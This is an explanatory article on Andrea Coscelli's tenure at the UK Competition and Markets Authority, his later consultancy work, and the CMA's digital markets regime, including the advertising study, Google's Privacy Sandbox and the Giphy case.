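# Andrea Coscelli on competition in digital markets and AI

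## Coscelli's career and the powers of the UK competition regulator

Andrea Coscelli is an Italian-British economist who ran the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) from July 2016 to July 2022. The CMA reviews mergers in the UK, studies markets and enforces competition and consumer law. Under Coscelli it set up a Digital Markets Unit to oversee the largest technology firms, and he argued that the UK should write rules for them in advance instead of waiting to punish them. Several of those firms now fund, host and distribute AI models, so his views on competition in AI draw interest, although he has said little about it. Since January 2023 he has been a partner at Keystone, a consultancy whose clients include large technology companies.

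### From consultant to chief executive

Coscelli took his first degree at Bocconi University in Milan and his doctorate at Stanford, where he worked on econometrics and industrial organisation, the study of how firms compete. He then spent more than ten years in economic consultancy, at firms including Lexecon, NERA and Charles River Associates, where he became a partner. Such consultants prepare the economic evidence that companies submit to competition authorities. In 2008 he moved to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and became its director of economic analysis for competition.

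Coscelli joined the CMA in 2013, although a few press accounts have him leading it from that year. The UK government's *New competition authority completes leadership team* (2013) reports that the business secretary, Vince Cable, announced the authority's first senior team, with Coscelli as executive director for markets and mergers. Alex Chisholm was already chief executive. After Chisholm left on 3 July 2016, Coscelli was acting chief executive for about a year. Lipman (2017), in *Coscelli Tapped To Lead UK Antitrust Watchdog Through Brexit*, reported his permanent appointment on 26 July 2017. He agreed in 2020 to stay two more years and announced in January 2022 that he would not seek another term, according to Dunton (2022), in *CMA chief exec announces plan to step down*. His last day was 27 July 2022.

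### The move to Keystone

Under the Business Appointment Rules, senior officials who leave UK government service for a paid job have to seek advice on it. Coscelli sought advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, and its public reply, *Advice letter* (2022), lists Uber, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Pfizer among the companies Keystone had worked for. When it announced the hire, Keystone (2022) described itself as a consultancy to "top technology companies, government agencies and global law firms". Coscelli told the Committee that he would give strategic, antitrust and regulatory advice to companies, law firms and governments other than the UK's. He expected some of that advice to concern new cases before the CMA, though he would not appear against the CMA in person.

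The Committee worried most about the information Coscelli had. As chief executive, he oversaw all the CMA's work and had access to commercially sensitive material about companies under investigation, and any of those companies, or a rival, might be a Keystone client. The Committee also saw a risk that people would think he could sway his former colleagues. It was much less worried that the job was a reward for favours, since he had made no decision specific to Keystone. The firm had done a little unpaid work for the CMA, helping it find digital experts and explaining the technical side of online advertising, but a project director had arranged that without him.

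So the Committee let him take the post on conditions. He had to wait six months from 24 June 2022, when the CMA took him off its most sensitive digital and pharmaceutical cases. For two years from his last day, he could not advise Keystone or its clients on any matter the CMA was considering while he ran it. During those two years he also could not lobby the CMA or the government, deal with either on Keystone's behalf, or advise on bids for their contracts. He was barred indefinitely from using privileged information.

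The CMA had proposed looser restrictions, with a general wait of three months, or six for anything involving Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta, Amazon or Pfizer. It also did not object to him contacting it directly about entirely new matters. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments ruled out such contact as inappropriate for a former head of the regulator. Coscelli started at Keystone on 3 January 2023, days after the wait ended. The two-year limits lapsed in July 2024.

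Coscelli's reassurance about joining Keystone is weaker than it looks. He said he had chosen the firm because it had no presence in Europe, which left little room for conflict with his time at the CMA. Keystone dated the opening of its London practice to July 2022, the month he left office, and said it had served major technology clients in the European region for a decade. He may have applied before the office opened. But the office's location was never much of a safeguard, because the technology companies on the CMA's own list of sensitive names are all American.

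In a 2026 speaker biography, Global Competition Review lists Coscelli as head of Europe at Keystone, a consultancy, where he advises companies and government bodies, focusing especially on the digital economy. He therefore has a commercial interest in the questions on which people ask for his opinion, which is a reason to read his remarks on AI with that interest in mind. Nothing in the record shows that a client has shaped his opinions, and it is not obvious whether his work would incline him towards more regulation or less. Large technology companies would mostly prefer fewer rules, while a consultancy that sells advice on regulation benefits from more.

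### What the CMA can order

During Coscelli's tenure the CMA had three main ways of dealing with a powerful company. It could review a deal, examine a whole market, or bring a case over the company's conduct.

Merger control is the busiest of these. The CMA can review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation", which means that two enterprises come under common ownership or control and the deal meets one of two size tests. Under the thresholds in the CMA's *A Quick Guide to UK Merger Assessment* (2021), either the target had UK turnover above £70 million, or the two businesses together supplied or bought at least a quarter of some good or service in the UK and the deal increased that share. For targets in a few fields, including AI, the turnover threshold was only £1 million. Control does not require a majority of the votes. Material influence over the other company's policy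 is enough, and is the lowest of the three levels of control that UK merger law recognises.

Companies do not have to tell the CMA about a merger, but many do because it can open a review on its own initiative. Between 25% and 30% of its initial reviews in the five years to 2021 began that way. The CMA can also forbid the companies to combine their operations during a review.

The initial review, Phase 1, lasts up to 40 working days. The CMA asks whether there is a realistic prospect that the deal will substantially lessen competition. If there is, it has to open an in-depth Phase 2 review, unless the companies offer a clear-cut remedy (usually the sale of a business) or one of a few narrow exceptions applies. Phase 2 lasts up to 24 weeks, with a possible extension of eight, and applies a higher standard, under which harm to competition must be more likely than not. At the end the CMA can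 prohibit the merger or make the companies sell parts of the business, even if they have already completed the deal. These powers deal only with the change that a merger brings about, so the CMA cannot use them against dominance that a company gained without acquisitions.

The CMA can carry out a market study to examine how a whole market works, but a study on its own can produce only findings and recommendations, for instance to government. To order changes, the CMA has to go on to a market investigation, where its wide powers include forcing companies to sell businesses and controlling prices. A memo by the law firm Weil, *UK Government Sets Out CMA Reform Agenda*, calls these powers a unique feature of the UK regime because the CMA need not establish that any company behaved anti-competitively. It has to find only that some feature of the market harms competition. The CMA cannot fine companies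 for past conduct under these powers. A study followed by an investigation can take over three years, according to *Pushing ahead*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

The CMA can also act against abuse of dominance, which the Competition Act 1998 prohibits. Dominance is roughly the legal term for having a great deal of market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing enough customers to make it unprofitable. A firm may lawfully be dominant, but it may not use that position to shut out rivals or exploit customers. If the CMA proves an abuse, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to stop. It can also close a case early by accepting binding promises from the company. Otherwise, it must define the market, establish dominance and prove the abuse well enough to survive an appeal. The resulting order covers only one company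 and one kind of conduct, and the CMA cannot use the case to write a general code for the future behaviour of the company or the industry.

### Who makes the decisions

Independent groups of at least three panel members decide the CMA's Phase 2 mergers and market investigations (CMA, 2016). The law did not give Coscelli the decision on the mergers that the CMA blocked between 2016 and 2022. The business secretary appointed the panel's members, who included bankers, academics, consumer advocates and a former High Court judge.

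Martin Coleman, who chaired the panel in Coscelli's last year, said in *Martin Coleman: Speech to the Law Society* (Coleman, 2022) that it had 33 members. He stressed that statute requires the groups to act independently of the CMA's board, on which Coscelli sat. The panel trains its members to challenge the Phase 1 decision and the views of CMA staff. Coleman counted 31 in-depth merger investigations and two market investigations since 2019. In Competition Act cases, two or three people, who may be senior staff or panel members, make the decision so that no single person settles the outcome.

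In its views on the Keystone appointment, the CMA told the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments that there was "no influence from the Board and CEO" in the panel's decisions. That is legally correct, but it was also convenient for the CMA to stress, since it was arguing that its former chief executive posed a limited risk.

A chief executive has influence in other ways. He sits on the board, which decides whether to launch a market study or refer a market for investigation, and which issues guidelines that the groups must take into account. The CMA itself, not the panel, makes the Phase 1 decisions that determine which mergers reach the panel. The groups also rely on staff. Coleman described a group of four that had the equivalent of about twelve full-time officials supporting it on a merger of two cargo-equipment makers. Coscelli can fairly take credit for hiring such people, for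 the choice of priorities and for what he urged the government to do, but not for the groups' decisions.

Coscelli (2022), in his farewell piece *Andrea Coscelli reflects on his time at the CMA*, slightly blurs the distinction between his own decisions and the institution's. He lists among his personal highlights the blocking of the supermarket merger between Sainsbury's and Asda in 2019, "in part because we believed" that it could raise grocery prices. "We" here means the CMA, and an inquiry group took the decision. An inquiry group also decided the case of Facebook's purchase of Giphy, the digital merger for which the CMA of those years is best known.

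The separation may not last, because in May 2026 the government announced a Competition Reform Bill that would replace the panel with committees of CMA board members and outside experts. Mondaq's *Refining the UK competition regime* quotes the complaint behind the bill, that the chief executive, chair and board are "prevented by statute" from taking part in decisions for which they answer to Parliament. Critics worry that the change would expose those decisions to political pressure, or appear to. The panel is still working, and the CMA has appointed new members whose terms start in September and October 2026.

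### Why digital markets strain these powers

A search engine that records which results people click can use each query to improve its results. Better results attract more users, whose queries help it improve faster than a smaller rival can. This data advantage works much like a network effect, in which a product such as a messaging app becomes more valuable to each user as other people join. More users also attract more advertisers, and the company can use the advertising revenue to pay phone makers to install its search engine as the default, which most people don't change. The rival then receives still fewer queries, and its results fall further behind even if its engineers are just as good.

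The loop need not involve wrongdoing, and it gives users better results. It also has limits, because the millionth query about tomorrow's weather does almost nothing to improve a search engine. The advantage of size lies in rare queries, which a small engine hardly ever receives. How much that advantage matters in a given market has to be established from evidence. But where the loop is strong, it can give a company lasting market power, which the CMA's older powers are poorly suited to address.

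Merger control applies only if the search company makes an acquisition. If it buys a start-up with few sales, the CMA has to judge whether the start-up would have grown into a serious competitor, which no one can observe once the deal goes ahead. When the product is free, the CMA also has no price to track and must assess quality and innovation, which are harder to measure. Authorities may have been too lenient as a result. The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* cite two reports from 2019, one by the government's Digital Competition Expert Panel and one by the consultancy Lear, that proposed changes to the guidelines to address a risk of under-enforcement.

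The CMA could challenge the payments to phone makers in an abuse case. It would have to show that the payments shut out rivals, while the company would argue that people simply like its product. The case can take years, during which the larger search engine keeps receiving the queries. A fine at the end does not give the rival back the queries it missed, and by then its investors may have left. Even if the CMA ordered the company to stop the payments, users would still be in the habit of using the larger engine.

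A market investigation is the closest fit, because the CMA could examine defaults, data and advertising together without having to prove a breach. It could, for example, make the company share some of its click data. But it would be choosing that remedy about three years after starting its inquiry, for a product that engineers change every week. If the company then gained the same advantage in a new way that the order did not cover, the CMA might have to start again with another study.

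## The advertising study and the case for a Digital Markets Unit

In July 2019 the CMA opened a market study of search engines, social media and the advertising that pays for both. The CMA examined whether Google and Facebook had market power, whether people had real control over their data, and whether secrecy and conflicts of interest distorted the sale of advertising. The main recommendation of the final report, *Online platforms and digital advertising* (2020), was a regulator that could write rules for the largest platforms in advance, an approach called ex ante regulation. Coscelli spent much of his last two years in office arguing for such a regulator.

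In 2019, before the study, the government's Digital Competition Expert Panel, led by the economist Jason Furman, had proposed a digital markets unit and a code of conduct. The CMA added the evidence and much of the detail.

### The evidence on Google and Facebook

The CMA can compel companies to hand over data in a market study, and it issued more than 100 formal demands in this one. It received over five terabytes of data, according to its slide summary, *Online platforms and digital advertising market study* (2020). Its analysts could therefore compare all of the several billion queries that people in the UK typed into Google and Bing during one week in February. The evidence from advertisers is thinner, because so few answered the pilot for a planned large survey that the CMA ran a smaller, qualitative one instead.

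Google took more than 90% of the £7.3 billion spent on UK search advertising in 2019. Facebook, including Instagram, took over half of the £5.5 billion spent on display advertising, the banners and videos that appear beside other content. YouTube, its nearest rival in display, took between 5% and 10%. Because a large share can come from having a good product, and the CMA accepted that Google and Facebook had grown by being better than their rivals, it looked for signs that competition no longer restrained them. Google's search advertising cost 30% to 40% more than Bing's for the same search terms. In 2018 Google earned a return of over 40% on its capital and Facebook around 50%, while the CMA estimated that investors needed about 9%.

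The price comparison is not decisive, because an advertisement on Google may be worth more than the same advertisement on Bing. The CMA conceded that some of the extra revenue might reflect better targeting. The profits are stronger evidence because they lasted for years without attracting a serious challenger, although accounting returns tend to overstate the profitability of companies whose main assets are software and reputation.

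Google paid about £1.2 billion in 2019 to be the default search engine on devices and browsers in the UK, most of it to Apple. Apple and Samsung told the CMA that limiting these deals would cost them money and might raise phone prices. The CMA replied that Google was unlikely to pay so much unless the deals protected even larger search profits. It concluded that the public probably lost more from expensive advertising and weaker competition than it gained from cheaper phones.

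The report's best-known figure, £500 per household, is the £14 billion that advertisers spent on digital advertising in 2019 divided by 28 million households. It is not an estimate of overcharging, since much of that spending would exist in any competitive market. The closest measure of an overcharge is excess profit. On its most cautious assumptions, the CMA estimated this at £1.7 billion for Google and £650 million for Facebook in 2018, or about £84 per household in total. The CMA thought that lost innovation probably did more harm than high prices, but it could not quantify that harm.

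### Why the CMA did not order remedies itself

The CMA could have opened a market investigation and ordered changes itself. It had concluded that the case met the legal test, and many respondents to its interim report urged it to go ahead. It declined mainly because the problems reinforced one another, so it wanted a regulator that could combine several remedies, test them and amend them as the markets changed. The government had also accepted the Furman panel's recommendations in March 2020 and asked the CMA to lead a taskforce on putting them into practice, so a parallel investigation might have interfered with the legislation. The CMA also wanted to spare companies the burden of an investigation during the pandemic. It said it would stand ready to act itself if ministers failed to legislate in good time.

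In hindsight, this gamble led to a long delay. At the usual pace of such investigations, orders against Google might have come around 2023, leaving aside appeals. The first rule under the new regime came in June 2026.

### Coscelli's argument

In *Digital Markets*, his October 2020 speech to the Fordham Competition Law Institute, Coscelli began with the power these companies have because they operate in many markets at once and stand between other businesses and their customers. They can extend that power from one market into the next, and use the second to protect the first. Google's browser and phone software, for instance, steer people to its search engine. He thought the case for regulation was "clearly made".

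In *Ahead of the curve*, his Bannerman lecture to an Australian audience in February 2021, Coscelli also argued that digital markets can tip towards monopoly quickly and are unlikely to correct themselves, while competition cases often end too late to prevent lasting harm. The European Commission's cases against Google support his point about delay. As the CMA had pointed out, the Commission took more than five years over Android, more than seven over shopping results and nine over the AdSense advertising service, not counting appeals.

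He wanted a code for named companies instead. A Digital Markets Unit would first decide which companies had strategic market status (SMS), which roughly meant lasting market power over a gateway that many others depend on. Each would get its own code, based on the principles of fair trading, open choices, and trust and transparency. The CMA preferred principles because detailed rules would soon go out of date. If a company broke its code, the unit could block or reverse the decision and impose a fine. It could also suspend the conduct while it investigated, which competition authorities seldom do.

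A code would restrain a powerful company without reducing its power, so the unit would also have "pro-competition interventions" aimed at the sources of that power. Coscelli's two examples were that Google might have to share its search data and Facebook might have to connect with smaller networks. Because of network effects, even a rival with a better product struggles to attract its first users. If its users could find their Facebook contacts and post to both networks at once, fewer of their friends would need to switch before the rival was worth joining. The CMA did not propose letting Facebook's users read and answer posts from other networks. It saw a risk that this would make all the networks alike, and the smaller ones generally opposed it.

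Coscelli's favourite precedent was Open Banking, a CMA remedy under which UK banks let customers share their account data with other companies. It had just passed two million users when he spoke at Fordham. He saw break-ups as a fallback if regulation failed.

His position on mergers hardened between the two speeches. At Fordham he said only that the CMA was considering a separate regime in which companies with SMS might have to report almost every deal and the CMA might apply a more cautious standard of proof. By February 2021 the CMA had recommended this lower standard to the government. Suppose, for example, that a dominant platform buys a start-up with a 30% chance of becoming a competitor worth £1 billion to consumers, and that the merger saves £50 million in costs. On average, consumers would lose £300 million and gain at most £50 million. But the CMA would normally have to allow the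 deal under the ordinary standard, because harm is less likely than not.

He backed this up by noting that the five largest digital firms made 400 acquisitions between 2008 and 2018, and no authority blocked any of them. This is weaker evidence than he suggested by calling it "powerful", because most of the 400 may have been harmless. His Instagram example is better. In emails from 2012, which a US congressional committee released in 2020, Mark Zuckerberg treated the purchase as a way to neutralise a competitor. The CMA's predecessor cleared the deal without seeing the emails. Coscelli thought that if it had seen them, it might have carried out an in-depth review first.

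He still thought competition law should serve the interests of consumers, with quality, innovation and privacy counted alongside price. If authorities also had to protect jobs or small businesses, he argued, unelected officials would have to decide how many jobs justify a higher price. He ended the Bannerman lecture by urging other agencies to make their new regimes compatible. He said their rules did not need to be identical, citing the supervisors of the largest international banks, who apply different national requirements towards a shared aim.

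### The design applied to Google's search data

When someone searches for a part for a discontinued boiler, Google has probably seen the query before and knows which result people chose, while a small search engine probably has not. In the CMA's week of data, a fairly large share of Bing's rare queries also appeared in Google's data, but only a very small share of Google's rare queries appeared in Bing's.

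Under the 2020 design, the unit would first designate Google in search. It would then order Google to give approved rivals records of what people searched for and clicked on. The records would omit user identifiers and give locations only by region or neighbourhood. Google would not share its ranked results, since a rival could use them to copy the product of Google's investment.

The small engine could now learn that people with this boiler usually choose a particular supplier, and move that supplier up its results. It would improve most on the queries where it is weakest. Some users would stay, and their clicks would add to its own data. It would still need to reach those users, so the CMA wanted the unit to deal with default settings first, starting with screens where people choose a search engine.

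Google objected that it could not guarantee how recipients would protect the data. It also argued that rivals could work out its rankings from the clicks alone, which would give every company less reason to invest in better search. After discussions with the UK's privacy regulator, the CMA was confident that it could solve the privacy problem. It took the risk of copying more seriously and left the unit to decide exactly which data to include and whether rivals should pay.

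### Objections and replies

The argument that intervention deters investment is much older than Google. In the version associated with the American judge Frank Easterbrook, if an authority wrongly leaves a monopoly alone, the market can correct the mistake, because high profits attract new competitors. If the authority wrongly intervenes, it deters investment, and no market force corrects that mistake. Coscelli accepted that intervention can have this "chilling" effect, but replied that markets that tip do not correct themselves, because high profits do not help a rival that cannot get the users or the data.

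So the central dispute is whether these companies' market positions would have weakened without intervention. The record on search supported Coscelli, since Google had handled around 90% of UK queries for a decade. The record on social media supports him less, because in 2020 the CMA counted TikTok among the entrants that posed no material threat to Facebook, and TikTok has since become a serious competitor for people's time.

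A regulator can also write bad rules. Coscelli readily conceded this, saying the CMA had seen well-meant rules for pharmacies and legal services end up protecting established firms. He also agreed that competition is preferable to regulation as a starting point, but argued that good regulation can create competition, as Open Banking had. That is true, but it assumes the rules will be well designed, which the critics doubt. The plan to test measures and revise them is a better safeguard than his general assurance.

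Coscelli said least about the regulator's discretion. Once the CMA has designated a company, it can impose tailored requirements "without passing any additional legal test", according to the law firm Steptoe's commentary, *The United Kingdom Competition and Markets Authority demurs from imposing conduct requirements*. The requirements need only be proportionate and serve one of the statutory purposes. At Fordham, Coscelli said that the regulator would still intervene on the basis of market power and be guided by past cases. He also said that companies would keep their rights of defence but should not be able to use them to stall. These are mostly promises about how officials would behave, and they put few limits on what officials could do.

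The chief executive also has a more direct part in these decisions than Coscelli had in merger decisions during his tenure. The CMA's case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, lists the five people responsible for the Google search investigation. They include his successor, Sarah Cardell, and only one member of the independent panel.

### From recommendation to law

The UK government promised a Digital Markets Unit in its *Government response to the CMA digital advertising market study*, and the unit opened inside the CMA in April 2021. It had no powers of its own, because those needed an Act of Parliament. In 2022, with still no bill before Parliament, Coscelli warned that Britain would become a "rule taker", living with rules others had written. The EU adopted its Digital Markets Act that year. Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers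 Act (DMCC Act) in May 2024, and the regime began on 1 January 2025, four and a half years after the advertising study.

Coscelli got most of what he had asked for. To designate a company, the CMA must find that the company has large and lasting market power in a digital activity and a strategically important position there. The company must also have turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, which, as Steptoe notes, rules out most British and European companies. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are rules tailored to that company. These must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, which are almost exactly the headings used in 2020. The Act also lets the CMA make pro-competition interventions, which can go as far as making a company sell part of its business.

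Coscelli did not get the lower standard of proof he wanted for mergers. Designated companies have to report their larger deals in advance, but the CMA judges those deals by the ordinary standard. The Act also departs from the 2020 plan, which has slowed the regime down. The CMA had wanted each designated company to have a code of conduct. Under the Act, designation itself imposes no conduct rules, and the CMA adds requirements one at a time and consults on each.

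The EU instead wrote a list of duties into its Digital Markets Act, which bind the companies the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. This leaves officials less discretion and puts rules in place sooner, although a duty written for all gatekeepers may suit some of them badly. It also does not guarantee quick results. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) describes Google's duty to share anonymised search data with other search engines, including chatbots that offer search. Google has been under that duty since March 2024, but the Commission had to open proceedings in January 2026 to specify what it required, and reached a decision only in July.

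Privacy turned out to be a harder problem than the CMA had expected in 2020. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, Google's method of protecting users had removed almost every rare search from the data. Rare searches can help identify the people who made them, but they are also the ones a small rival most needs. The Commission ordered Google to provide fresher and more detailed data, under contracts and audits, at a price that reflects the cost of sharing it. It is too early to know how many users rivals will gain.

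On search data, at least, Coscelli's warning came true in the UK despite the Act. In June 2025 the CMA decided to wait for the outcome of the American government's case against Google before considering access to search data or limits on default deals. The measures it has imposed since are narrower. Under the CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026), Google must pass on a person's search data, free of charge, to a company that the person has authorised. This may help a cashback app, but it does little for a search engine that needs to know what millions of people clicked on. The CMA itself presented the measure as putting UK users "on a par with those in the EU".

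### How far the CMA has used the regime

In *The CMA's approach to digital markets regulation*, Cardell (2024) expected the CMA to open three or four designation investigations in the first year, and it opened three. The CMA designated Google in search on 10 October 2025, and Apple and Google in their mobile platforms on 22 October. It imposed its first conduct requirement, on Google's use of publishers' content, on 3 June 2026, seventeen months after the regime began. On 17 June it added the data portability rule and a requirement that Google rank search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI Overviews. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply with the ranking rule.

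Other measures are still at the proposal stage. The CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*, its overview of the regime, lists consultations on three further requirements:

- Apple and Google would have to let app developers steer customers to ways of paying outside the app stores.
- Google would have to give people more choice over which search service they use.
- Apple would have to open up the iPhone's contactless chip.

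The overview lists no pro-competition interventions. In October 2026 the CMA also proposed to designate Microsoft in business software. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that the CMA will decide in 2027.

The pace has drawn complaints. Macfarlanes' *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google*, another law firm's commentary, says the CMA began using its powers only "after considerable delay". Critics can also point to the app stores, where in February 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google, on matters such as how they review and rank apps, instead of imposing requirements.

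The CMA defended the commitments as a way to get immediate benefits without "a formal and lengthy process", and said that it would move swiftly to formal requirements if the companies broke them. This is a reasonable defence of one decision, since a promise that takes effect now may be worth more than a rule that arrives in a year. But Coscelli wanted rules in advance because formal cases took too long, and the CMA now describes its own rule-making as lengthy too. The commitments are also weaker than rules. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* points out that they sit outside the mechanisms that the Act provides for commitments. If Apple broke one, the CMA would still have to begin the formal process of imposing a requirement.

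## Technical staff, the Google and Facebook cases, and the charge of overreach

A regulator needs staff who can tell whether a company's software follows the rules. In 2017 the CMA had few, and Coscelli began hiring more. While his digital markets regime still lacked legislation, the CMA also used its existing powers against two of the largest technology companies. It obtained promises from Google about changes to the Chrome browser, and it made Facebook sell Giphy, a library of the short looping animations called GIFs. The Giphy case and several blocked mergers gave the CMA a reputation for overreach, which later made it a target for ministers who wanted more investment.

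### The data unit

Coscelli announced a technology team in November 2017. UKTN's *The UK's competition watchdog wants to keep up with AI* (2017) quotes him as saying that some companies had "a lot of internal knowledge that we don't necessarily have". He wanted the CMA to be ready for big digital cases after Brexit. The Register's *It's 2017 and the UK's competition watchdog just got a data-tech team* (2017) lists online price-fixing by algorithm among the regulator's worries. The CMA hired Stefan Hunt, who had run a similar team at the UK's financial regulator, to lead the new group of around ten people.

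The Data, Technology and Analytics (DaTA) unit opened in February 2019 and soon outgrew that plan. The CMA had recruited 15 data scientists by May (CMA, 2019), and the team numbered 20 by October, according to the CMA's *Tech insights and agile working in the data unit* (2019). Hunt (2022), in *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies*, put the total at almost 50 in June 2022, a month before Coscelli left. Some of that growth is probably relabelling, since the total includes digital forensics, and the CMA already had a digital forensics unit in 2017. The newer recruits included behavioural scientists and "technology insight" specialists, who explain how a product works and what a proposed change would do to it.

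Hunt thought the unit was most useful when it lent one or two specialists to a case team. During the advertising study, a data engineer who already knew something about online tracking proposed a new line of inquiry and wrote the appendix on it, which became a resource for later cases. In the study of Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, specialists examined the security risks of opening up app stores and browsers, and ways to reduce them. The unit also built software for the CMA to use, such as a portal that checks whether companies' submissions are in the right format.

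In an exit interview with Bloomberg, *Big Tech's UK Antitrust Cop Steps Down With Job Not Quite Done*, Coscelli counted the technical teams among his best achievements and said many other agencies were following the CMA's example. Some agencies had hired technical staff before the CMA did. By Hunt's own account, the US Federal Trade Commission had had a chief technologist since 2011, and the Dutch authority hired its first data scientist in 2016. The CMA stood out for the size of its teams. France's digital unit started with five people in 2020, and Australia's data analysis unit had 19 in 2022.

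### Testing algorithms

In January 2021 the CMA published a paper, *Algorithms*, on how automated systems can harm consumers and competition. One concern was personalised pricing, in which a shop's software uses a customer's device or browsing to estimate what that person will pay. This can lower prices for people who would otherwise not buy. It does harm when customers cannot see it, or when those least able to shop around pay the most. Another concern was self-preferencing, where a platform ranks its own products above better offers from rivals.

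The paper also covered collusion by pricing software, which can happen in several ways. Sellers who have already agreed on a price can use software to enforce it, as two companies selling posters on Amazon did in a case the CMA decided in 2016. Competitors can also hand their pricing to the same supplier, whose program sets all their prices with knowledge of each. The most speculative possibility is that separate programs learn by trial and error that undercutting a rival provokes retaliation, and settle on a high price without anyone intending it. Competition law might not cover this, because it generally requires some agreement or contact between the companies. Most of the evidence for it comes from simulations. In a study of German petrol stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations adopted pricing software, but they had to infer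 from price patterns which stations had adopted it.

An investigator can test some of this from outside. The CMA could set up many artificial customers who differ in only one respect, such as their location, and compare the prices they see. But artificial customers lack the long histories of real ones, so the method may miss the most important personalisation. If the company cooperated or the CMA used legal powers, the CMA could test the company's systems directly. To find out whether a marketplace favours its own products, for example, it could change only the seller's name, keep the price, delivery time and reviews constant, and see whether the product's ranking changes. Reading the code alone often reveals little about a machine-learning system, because its behaviour depends on what it learned from data.

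Such tests need powers that the CMA has only in its digital markets work. In January 2026 the UK government's consultation *Refining our competition regime* proposed extending these powers to ordinary competition and consumer cases. The CMA could then make a company produce simulated outputs, change what it shows to users, or run a specified test while CMA experts watched. At present, the CMA can demand documents and information in such cases, but this may take several rounds of requests and still not reveal what an algorithm does.

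The law firm Freshfields objected that Parliament designed these powers for a handful of companies and that they remain untested. ITIF's *Comments to the UK Department for Business and Trade for Its Consultation* (2026), from an American think-tank whose funders include large technology companies, warned that the CMA's "tinkering" would harm consumers. The objection is somewhat persuasive for live experiments, which change what real customers see, but much less so for simulations, which affect nobody outside the company.

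Nothing has come of the proposal yet. The CMA's response, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, supports the vast majority of the government's package. But the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), which summarise the Competition Reform Bill, do not mention algorithms. Norton Rose Fulbright caution against concluding that ministers have dropped the idea. At the end of October 2026 the government was still analysing the responses.

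### Google's Privacy Sandbox

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. A third-party cookie comes from a different company, usually an advertising company, whose code runs on the page. If someone looks at walking boots in an online shop and then reads a newspaper's website, an advertising company with code on both sites can use its cookie to recognise the browser, show an advertisement for the boots, and record whether the reader goes back to buy them. Newspapers can charge more for advertising space when advertisers know this much about their readers.

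In January 2020 Google announced that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox were already blocking them to protect privacy. Google planned to replace the cookies with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. Chrome would work out a user's interests from their browsing history and pass only those to advertisers. It would also report how many people bought something after seeing an advertisement, adding delays and random error so that no one could identify an individual.

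This was a problem because Google also sells advertising. It would still know a great deal about people from its search engine, YouTube and their Google accounts, while its rivals would lose their main way of following users between sites and depend on tools Google had designed. Advertisers might then move their money from independent websites to Google's own. Google's later trial suggests the websites had reason to worry. In early 2024, publishers using its Ad Manager service lost 34% of their revenue from automated sales without cookies, and still lost 20% with the Sandbox tools switched on.

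The CMA opened a competition case in January 2021, before Google made the change, and accepted binding commitments in February 2022. Google promised to design the tools without favouring its own advertising business, and not to use Chrome browsing histories to target advertising after the cookies were gone. It also agreed to consult the industry and test the tools publicly. Most importantly, it could not remove the cookies until the CMA was satisfied about competition. Google had to give at least 60 days' notice, and the CMA could extend that to 120 days or reopen the case.

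An independent trustee monitored Google's compliance with help from a technical expert, and Google and the CMA published regular progress reports. The DaTA unit had three people on the case in mid-2022. They attended the key meetings with Google and worked with economists on trials that would measure the effect on competition. Hunt estimated that advertisers spent at least $150 billion a year worldwide on the kind of advertising at stake, so a small error in the design could have cost a lot.

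Google postponed removing the cookies three times. In July 2024 it gave up the plan and said it would ask users to choose instead, but it dropped that idea in April 2025. Because the cookies were staying, the CMA no longer had a reason for the commitments and released Google from them in October 2025. Google then retired most of the Sandbox tools.

The Google case was a success for early intervention, but an unusual one. The CMA got binding commitments in 13 months under the ordinary competition law that Coscelli considered too slow. However, Google had announced its plan two years ahead and needed the industry's cooperation to carry it out, and few companies give a regulator that much warning. The CMA's influence on the outcome is also hard to judge, because advertisers and publishers were fighting the plan anyway. Chrome still allows the cookies, so its users did not get the privacy they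 were promised in 2020.

### Facebook and Giphy

Facebook bought Giphy in May 2020, reportedly for $400 million. People searched Giphy's library from inside other apps, including Snapchat, TikTok, Twitter and Facebook's own. In November 2021 an independent CMA inquiry group ordered Facebook, by then called Meta, to sell all of Giphy.

The group was concerned that Facebook could weaken other social networks by cutting off their access to Giphy's GIFs or demanding more of their users' data in return, because Giphy's only large competitor was Tenor, which Google owned. The group also thought the deal had removed a potential rival in display advertising, where Facebook had nearly half of a £7 billion UK market. Before the merger, American brands such as Pepsi and Dunkin' Donuts had paid Giphy to promote GIFs featuring their products. Giphy had considered taking this service to other countries,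 but Facebook shut the service down when it bought the company.

Meta challenged the decision on six grounds, and in June 2022 the Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected five of them. Those five mainly concerned whether the CMA could find a "substantial" loss of competition from a business that Giphy had barely begun, whether the evidence supported that finding, and whether a sale was justified. The tribunal accepted that a merger can harm competition by ending a company's efforts to become a rival, even if no one can say how far those efforts would have got. It upheld the sixth ground, on fairness, because the CMA had withheld relevant information from Meta, including that Snapchat's owner had bought Gfycat, a smaller GIF library. The CMA disclosed the information, reconsidered the case and reached the same conclusion in October 2022. Meta accepted it and sold Giphy to the image library Shutterstock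 in 2023 for $53 million.

The tribunal's ruling is weaker support for the CMA than the count of five to one suggests, because the tribunal considered whether the CMA had acted rationally and fairly, not whether it was right about Giphy. The advertising evidence on that second question was thin. Giphy had paying customers and a plan, which is more than many supposed future rivals have. But it had never sold advertising in the UK or made a profit, and private messages are an awkward place to put advertisements. Giphy might have become a useful niche service for brands, but it was unlikely to compete seriously with Facebook.

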